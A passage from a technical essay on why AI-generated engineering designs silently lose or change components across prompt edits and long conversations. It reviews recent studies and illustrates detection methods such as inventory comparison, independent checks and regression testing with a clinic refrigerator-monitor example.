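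The third method is to edit the existing design. The model changes only what it needs to in a saved parts list, circuit file or program, so a part stays unless the model removes it. Coding agents usually combine editing with a continuing conversation, which makes it harder to tell which of the two explains a result.

### Requirements that arrive over several turns

The best-known experiment on continuing conversations, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), took complete instructions and split them into pieces that a simulated user gave over several turns. One of the original instructions asked for a playlist with 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5. In the split version, the user first asked for a 35-minute playlist, then named the artists, and later gave the time for each.

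Models scored 39% lower on average when an instruction was split across several turns than when they received it all at once. The tests covered 15 models, now mostly superseded, and six kinds of task, including programming and database queries. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 97% to 73% on programming and from 93% to 46% on database queries.

Models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a bulleted list in one prompt, so splitting the information was not the main cause of the decline. For the two models tested this way, the advantage of the single prompt disappeared when the information came in as few as two turns.

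Conversations mostly hurt consistency. Laban and colleagues compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th) for each task. In conversations, good runs scored about 16% lower, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't solve the problem, because a small difference in an early reply becomes part of the input for every later one. Variation grew in much the same way in the chained architecture diagrams.

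The researchers found that models often answered before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on those first answers. If the refrigerator monitor's first draft assumes Wi-Fi, later drafts may keep Wi-Fi even after the engineer says that the clinic has no network. Repeating the earlier requirements at every turn helped, but the results were still worse than with a single complete prompt. The researchers advise users to collect their requirements into one instruction and use it to start a new conversation.

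The simulated conversations were simpler than most real ones. The user added information but never changed a requirement, and each task had a known answer or reference to score against. An engineer who is still working out what to ask for can't write the complete prompt at the start.

### Newer models and the effect of their own replies

Later models still lose performance in these conversations. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.224 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest with complete instructions, but Luna lost less. *TurnWise* (2026) also reports that GPT-5 Chat does worse in conversations than in single-turn tasks.

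To find out whether the models' own replies were responsible, Li and colleagues replaced all but the last reply in each finished conversation with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027, but scores rose by 0.223 when the task was to write commands for other software and fell by 0.133 when it was programming. Earlier code apparently helped the model more than it misled it. A technical design is probably more like a program than a set of commands, so deleting the old drafts may not help.

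Among selected conversations that had gone badly, replacing one reply improved the result in 64%. This may overstate the effect, because the researchers tried replacing each earlier reply in turn and a failed conversation may succeed on a second attempt anyway. In a check on 40 of the Qwen conversations, replacing a reply still gave better results than rerunning the conversation unchanged, by 0.085 on average.

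Corrections can also cause errors because the old value remains in the conversation. In tests for *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a user revised a price several times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a price the user had already replaced. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more reliable. An engineer who changes an alarm threshold from 8°C to 7°C and then to 7.5°C should check that the design uses 7.5°C.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that performance still dropped when models could search reference documents, partly because splitting a question across turns changed what the search returned. Training may help more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in multi-turn conversations from 44.7% to 71.7% by training the model to hold back its answer in the earlier turns and to follow its own single-turn behavior in the final one.

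### Do prohibitions fade?

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that in long conversations, models stop obeying instructions to avoid something but keep obeying instructions to do something. If this were true of designs, a model would become less likely to obey "Do not use a lithium battery" as a conversation went on, but would still obey "Include a buzzer."

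In the experiment, a model helped investigate a failing web application. Near the start, it read eight rules about the form of its replies. Three required something, such as an incident number, and five banned something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and software checked whether the report followed the rules.

Gamage tested 12 models but recorded results for individual rules for only four of them. The table compares reports requested at turn 5 with those requested at turn 25. These conversations did not include the extra tool descriptions that Gamage added in another condition. Each percentage comes from 30 conversations.

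| Model | No bullet points | No code blocks | Include the incident number | End with a set marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% → 20% | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60% → 10% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% → 63% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 43% → 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

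The table supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Compliance with the ban on bullet points clearly declined in Mistral and Qwen, and Mistral also used more code blocks. Nemotron's results fluctuated without a steady decline, and Gemma followed every rule. In all four models, the bans on headings, first-person pronouns and the word "however" held in at least 87% of reports at every length tested. Qwen also failed to follow a positive instruction consistently, leaving out the closing marker in more than half of its reports even at turn 5.

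Bullet points suit a long incident report, so the result may have more to do with the model reverting to a strong habit than with prohibitions in general. Once a model has used bullets in one reply, it can also copy its own example in later ones. In Vasileva's single-prompt tests, a ban on a particular word was one of the most durable constraints.

Gamage argues that security rules such as "never reveal a password" are likely to decay in the same way, but tested only formatting rules. In designs, a ban is probably most at risk when it rules out what the model would normally choose. For example, if most battery-powered monitors use lithium cells, an engineer who has banned lithium cells should check the battery type after every revision.

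### Editing instead of starting again

Two programming experiments tested whether code still meets earlier requirements as a model keeps changing it. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 542 short programming tasks and asked for seven successive changes to each program, such as checking inputs, accepting more kinds of input, and saving earlier results for reuse. They reran the original tests after every change.

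Between 40% and 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, lost behavior that had worked earlier. The most common cause was new code that conflicted with an earlier requirement, and the largest losses followed requests to check inputs or accept more kinds of input. DeepSeek-V3's final score rose from 75.8% to 87.9% when the software reran the earlier tests after each change and, if any failed, let the model retry from the last working version.

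The six models are old. Ma and colleagues also ran each conversation only once, and a model can make a mistake each of the eight times it rewrites a program, so some of the losses could be run-to-run variation.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, tested editing more directly, and with current models. Agents worked on real software projects whose files stayed in place from one request to the next. Each of the 61 tasks had between two and eight stages, and the researchers gave the requirements in three ways:

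- all at once, for a single working session
- one stage at a time, with each request continuing the same conversation
- one stage at a time, with up to two reports of failures at each stage for the agent to fix

Across 12 models, agents completed 40.3% of tasks when they received the full specification at the start, 51.6% when they received requests gradually, and 64.1% when they also received failure reports. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 59.0%, 68.9% and 72.1%. A task counted as complete only if the agent met every requirement without breaking the project's existing functions.

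This is the opposite of what Laban and colleagues found, but the conditions were very different. The agents could inspect their files and run the software, and each request added to an existing program. They also got more chances to work on the code when the requirements came gradually, which could explain part of the improvement. In the earlier experiment, a model had only the conversation to work from, and late information could change the whole answer.

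Feng and colleagues found that even with editing, 11.4% of the previously working requirements they checked failed at a later stage. With failure reports, agents fully corrected only 15.4% of failed stages within two attempts. In 20.9% of cases where an agent repaired a requirement, another was still broken.

A saved design also keeps early decisions that no longer fit. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which tests agents on repeatedly extending their own code, describes a search program that matches text patterns. If users later need it to recognize the structure of code, the whole architecture has to change. Similarly, an engineer who adds five more refrigerators to the monitor's specification may need a different design rather than the old one with five more sensors.

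None of these editing experiments counted components in hardware, but they suggest that editing is a good way to add a requirement that fits the existing design, as long as someone also tests the old requirements. Regenerating from one complete specification makes more sense when the basic concept has changed, though every part then needs checking again. Continuing a long conversation without a saved design has the weakest support of the three, because the model must reconstruct the current design from a mixture of old drafts and new requests.

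### Prompt debt

Some developers call the long-term problems these additions cause prompt debt, by analogy with technical debt, the future work that quick fixes create in software. The blog post *You can’t be model agnostic if you’re hand-tuning prompts* describes how it builds up. A user reports an error, and a developer adds a sentence to prevent it. If the error returns, the developer repeats the sentence more forcefully. Eventually each fix breaks an earlier one, colleagues can't understand the prompt, and the team can't change models because the fixes suit only the current one.

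This is a practitioner's view, not an experimental result. The post does show that companies repeat instructions, and it counts seven places where the prompt for Claude Code tells the Opus model to return several tool calls in one response. But repetition alone doesn't show that a prompt has become fragile. The companies may have tested the repetition and found that it helped.

The experiments support parts of the argument by showing that instructions can conflict, that a late one can displace an early one, and that a rewrite that helps one model may do nothing for another. Anthropic also removed most of Claude Code's standing instructions with no measurable loss in its coding tests, which suggests that old fixes can remain in a prompt after they are no longer needed. But no experiment here followed a real team's prompt over months of revisions, so it is unknown how fast prompt debt grows.

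The post recommends defining a system's behavior by measurements instead of prose, and letting software search for the wording that scores best. For the monitor, one measurement could be whether the buzzer still has power when the mains fails. A new sentence in the prompt can't change that test, whereas "Do not remove the battery" competes with 19 other instructions.

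## How engineering teams can detect and limit unwanted changes

A test can catch a mistake that the engineer has already thought of, such as a buzzer that has no power when the mains fails. To catch other mistakes, the engineer can compare each new design with the last accepted one and look for the reason behind each difference.

### Comparing inventories

The comparison takes five steps.

1. Record the accepted design's component inventory, the connections between the parts and the reason for each part. Keep this record outside the prompt.
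2. Edit the prompt and generate a new design.
3. Merge synonyms, then list every component that is missing, added or connected differently.
4. Trace each difference to a requirement.
5. If the new design still meets every requirement, accept it and update the record. Otherwise, repair it or keep the old design.

Part of the record for the refrigerator monitor might look like this.

| Component | Reason |
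|---|---|
| Battery backup | Powers the alarm during a power cut |
| Charger | Keeps the battery full |
| Buzzer | Sounds the alarm |
| Cellular modem | None in the specification |
| Door sensor | None in the specification |

Filling in the second column can reveal unwritten requirements. The specification requires an alarm, which the buzzer already provides, so the modem has no stated purpose. The engineer asks the clinic and learns that the building is empty at night, so the alarm must reach someone at home. The engineer adds this requirement to the specification and the record. The clinic has no use for the door sensor, so the engineer marks it as optional.

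The engineer then adds "The clinic has mains power" to the prompt and generates the design again. The comparison shows that the battery backup is missing. According to the record, the backup powers the alarm during a power cut. No other part of the new design can do that, so the engineer rejects the design.

Because the sentence added no requirement, the engineer can keep the old design. If the sentence has to stay in the prompt for future designs, the engineer could add "The alarm must work for eight hours without mains power." This requirement is safer than "Do not remove the battery", which a design with a ten-minute battery would satisfy.

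The procedure can't find a part that was already missing from the accepted design, such as a button for testing the battery, so the first inventory needs the most careful review. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on generated hardware designs, though evidence supports some of its steps.

Teams can detect unwanted changes by comparing lists of parts instead of asking a model whether two designs are equivalent. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much documents changed as models edited them. Its software broke each document into components, such as a recipe's ingredients, quantities and steps, and compared those. General measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4's judgment, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in the component scores. The component scores were themselves the standard, so this result shows that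 the methods disagree but doesn't prove which is right. But a component comparison will always register a change from 200 to 800 grams of butter, which a general measure may treat as minor.

### Checks that don't depend on the prompt

An edit to the prompt can't change the recorded inventory. It can't change other checks either, if someone writes them before the edit and stores them separately. For example, a program could remove the mains supply from the list of connections and trace the remaining power lines to see whether they reach the buzzer. A simple calculation can show whether a battery included in the design is too small. If the monitor uses half a watt, it needs 4 watt-hours to run for eight hours without mains power, so a 3-watt-hour battery fails the check.

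Cloud engineers can run such checks automatically because code describes the whole design. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks created from 34 cloud projects. In each task, a model receives a project's code and an instruction, such as to add a gateway that sends requests to another service. Software turns the resulting code into a list of cloud resources and their relationships. Tests then check, without deploying the system, whether the requested resources exist, have the right permissions and connect correctly.

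These tests can catch partly correct designs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the 20 models, passed 53% of the individual tests but completed only 34% of the tasks. The models are old, but this kind of test works on any model's output.

The tests can't catch the loss of something the instruction never mentioned. Tarasova and colleagues deliberately matched them to the instructions, so any solution that followed an instruction would pass. If the engineer had never learned that the clinic is empty at night, a monitor without a modem would pass tests written this way. The inventory comparison would still flag the missing modem, because the old design had one. The researchers also warn that code can pass the tests and still be inefficient, misconfigured or insecure.

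*LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification* (Qiao and Dick, 2026) describes DEVICES, a system that turns hardware compatibility rules into checks. It starts with the parts' datasheets, which list electrical and other limits, and a plain-English description of how the parts connect. A language model turns the description into a graph showing which parts share power supplies, data lines and physical surroundings. For each of these, rules written in advance specify which figures to compare and how. The model finds the figures and writes a short program to do the arithmetic instead of doing it itself.

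One rule compares the parts' peak power demand with what the supply can deliver:

sum of (peak demand of each part / efficiency of its supply path) ≤ guaranteed output of the supply

Suppose the monitor's modem needs up to 4 watts, the other parts need 1 watt, and 80% of the battery's power reaches them. The battery must then deliver up to 5 / 0.8, or 6.25 watts. A 5-watt battery might work at first but fail when the modem sends its first alarm.

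In Qiao and Dick's test on seven designs with 34 datasheets, DEVICES carried out 97.5% of the checks correctly. A model that received the same rules and the complete datasheets at once scored 62.7%, and a model that received the datasheets without the rules scored 14.9%. The last figure is hard to interpret because a check counted as correct only if it followed the required procedure, which that model had not received. The scores also don't measure how many faulty designs each system would catch.

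DEVICES would probably approve the monitor without a battery, since the remaining 11 parts can still be compatible with one another. Qiao and Dick explicitly exclude the question of whether a system does its job. An engineer therefore needs a test for required parts to catch a missing battery, as well as a compatibility check to catch a battery that is too weak. DEVICES also can't yet check switching regulators, a common type of power converter, because their datasheets often give efficiency as a graph.

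### Feeding failures back to the model

When a check fails, the engineer can send the result to the model and ask for a repair. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps when a model translates C programs to Rust. Software compiled each translation, then ran it and the original on many inputs to look for differences. If the software found an error, it sent the error message back to the model.

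In one study, GPT-4o mini translated 50 files. The calculated chance that at least one of five runs would succeed was 69% with no feedback, 78% with one round of feedback and 79% with up to four. After the first round, starting again was often a better use of money than further repairs. The newer GPT-5 mini also gained most from the first round.

In SWE-InfraBench, a second attempt raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 34% to 44% when the model received brief test results, and to 64% when it received detailed ones. Some of the detailed messages contained the values that the tests expected, so the gain is a poor measure of the model's ability, but an engineer who wants a working monitor has no reason to withhold those values. More importantly, feedback helps the model fix only what the checks cover. A new design has only its requirements to check against, without the complete reference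 that an original program provides for a translation, so the engineer should compare the inventory again after each repair.

Teams that can check results automatically can also vary the prompt on purpose and keep the best result. Weiss and colleagues tried 51 changes to the C code that didn't affect its behavior, such as renaming variables, and most had little effect on the translations. Choosing the best result from 20 varied versions raised the success rate by up to 9% compared with the unchanged code. This may overstate the benefit of variety, because 20 versions also give each file more attempts.

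Comparing several generated designs can help in the same way, but a majority vote is a poor way to choose the parts. In the invented test results for the refrigerator monitor, only 55% of designs from the edited prompt had a battery. A majority vote among three such designs would keep the battery 57% of the time, barely more often than a single design would. But at least one of the three would include it 91% of the time. The engineer should therefore find out why a part was included, even if it appears in only one design.

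### Restricting edits to named parts

The engineer can have the model edit the saved design instead of regenerating it, and can specify which parts the model may change. This would have kept the battery in the design, because the engineer would have had to decide which parts "The clinic has mains power" affects, and it doesn't affect any of them.

Without limits on what they may change, models often change more than they need to. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python programs and asked models to fix them. One program needed only a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Its version passed the same tests as the one-line repair, so the tests did not detect the extra changes.

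The researchers then asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible. Unnecessary changes fell from about 20% of the code to 13%, with reductions in all 50 model configurations, and the share of working programs rose by 2.3 percentage points. A stricter method is to have software reject any output that alters a part the engineer didn't name.

Too strict a limit can prevent necessary changes. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that frontier models changed 3.5 lines unnecessarily on average, compared with 1.5 for models trained on developers' edits. But the trained models tended to leave alone any code that a developer had just changed, even when it needed more work. If an engineer adds a humidity sensor and allows no other change, the data logger may never record the sensor's readings. The model should be able to request permission to change another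 part.

Repeated edits can gradually remove content from a document. In the document experiment, Laban and colleagues had 19 models make 20 successive edits to documents from 52 professions. The three best models lost 3–6% of the content in the first two edits and an average of 25% by the end. However, 17 of the 19 models edited Python files without loss.

Giving four of the models simple tools for editing files and running code made the results slightly worse. However, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* cautions that this basic setup doesn't represent systems built for specific kinds of work. The edits were also large. One split an accounting ledger into several files and then merged them again, so adding a sensor to a parts list would probably do less damage. Still, small losses can add up, so the engineer should compare each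 new version of a design with both the previous version and the last one a person reviewed.

### Testing prompts like software

A team that reuses a prompt can run the comparison automatically whenever someone changes the prompt or the model. This is a form of regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to check whether a change broke something that used to work.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Promptware Engineering* that teams number each version of a prompt, record why they changed it and keep a way to restore earlier versions. They cite research finding that developers documented only 21.9% of prompt changes in real projects. The proposal is sensible, but Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is untested.

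Because results vary between runs, Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold, such as requiring at least 80% of runs to give a very similar result. That might be enough for the monitor's door sensor, but it is unacceptable for the battery, because one design in five could be missing it.

*From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) describes defining a regression in such systems as an open challenge. For designs, teams can use the recorded reasons and count a change as a regression if it leaves a requirement unmet. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly recommends a fixed set of tests that check for broken constraints but allow the wording of the output to change.

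The team should also rerun the tests when it changes models. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether models preserved the small tests that programmers write inside Python code. Claude Haiku 3 and Haiku 4.5 kept all of them, but Haiku 3.5 removed all of them. Regression tests would also show whether higher reasoning effort or an instruction compiler helps with the team's own designs.

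*Instruction Bleed* (2026) recommends checking whether a new section of a prompt changes behavior that the other sections control. It suggests testing a sample of instruction pairs, because testing them all soon becomes impractical. A prompt with 20 instructions has 190 pairs, and a public library of 10,000 add-on instructions has about 50 million. *CASPER* (2026) ranks groups of tests so that a team with a small budget can run the most useful ones first. After one prompt change, its ranking did 49% better than a baseline. For a design, teams could start with the parts that have the most serious reasons in the record.

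### Training models to ignore harmless wording

Model developers can also try to remove the sensitivity itself, usually by training a model on several phrasings of each task. Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its answers, but Sadrieh found that different phrasings produce partly conflicting adjustments. For 57% of the parameters in a small Llama model, at least two phrasings of the same example produced opposite adjustments. Averaging the adjustments canceled about a fifth of their size.

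Sadrieh developed two methods to prevent this. They discard a fifth of the adjustments from each phrasing, then average only the adjustments that go in the majority direction for each parameter. In two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, this roughly halved how much the score for a single example varied between phrasings. Accuracy fell somewhat in one model but not in the other.

The advantage disappeared in two models with 8 billion parameters, which Sadrieh trained using a method that needs less computing power and adjusts only a small set of added parameters. In all four models, the gap between scores on the best and worst phrasings remained large, at 34–57% of the average score. Each training run took six to ten hours on one to four high-end processors. In one of six difficult examples Sadrieh inspected, the more consistent model gave the same wrong answer to every phrasing.

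NVIDIA's *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity* describes the company's simpler approach for its Nemotron models. Early versions scored 82% on science questions that began "Select the best answer" but 74% with "Which of the following is true?" The company says phrasing changed accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, partly because the models put correct answers in the wrong format. To fix this, NVIDIA had a model write about 1,000 different instructions and used other prompts to check them. It then gave 25% of the training questions a standard instruction and 75% a varied one.

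In a guide to its own software, NVIDIA says the mixture made its models more robust, and that too much variety hurts performance with the standard instruction. But it gives no scores from before and after the training, so readers can't judge how large the gain was.

Both projects used tasks with short answers rather than parts lists, and the correct answer stayed the same whenever the wording changed. Engineers need a model whose design stays the same after a harmless paraphrase but changes when a new sentence alters what the system must do. Neither project tested that combination. Most engineering teams also use models they can't retrain in this way, so they will still need to check the designs.

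### How much testing is enough

How much testing a design needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. For an early concept sketch, variation between designs is useful. An engineer might run five wordings of a prompt once each and discover that a replaceable battery could do the job of a rechargeable one and its charger. Tracing every difference to a requirement would waste time at this stage.

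A team that plans to build the design should use the inventory comparison and any automatic checks it has. Qiao and Dick quote an industry average of $44,000 per circuit board revision, so generating even a hundred extra designs is likely to be cheap by comparison.

If people's safety depends on the design, the team also needs repeat runs and human review. Repeat runs can reveal that the chosen design lacks a necessary part that other designs include. The reviewer should understand how the system could fail and see both the list of differences and the reason for each part.

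Repeat runs also show how an edit affects a prompt that the team will use again. To decide how many to do, the engineer first chooses the smallest change in a component's inclusion rate that would matter. If *p*₁ is the current rate and *p*₂ is the rate that would cause concern, each prompt needs about this many runs:

*n* = 8 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

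| Current inclusion rate | Rate that would cause concern | Runs of each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 22 |
| 90% | 70% | 60 |
| 90% | 80% | 200 |
| 50% | 40% | 390 |

If the current rate is unknown, the engineer can estimate the number of runs needed for each prompt by dividing 4 by the square of the smallest change that matters. Detecting a change of 20 percentage points takes 4 / 0.2², or 100 runs of each prompt, and detecting a change of 10 points takes 400. These numbers apply to one component chosen in advance. Testing all 12 components, with a correction for multiple tests, takes about 75% more runs.

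Any omission of the battery matters. If the battery appears in all of *n* designs, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true omission rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 1% after 300 runs. No number of runs can bring that limit to zero, so someone still has to check that the design the clinic will use includes the battery.
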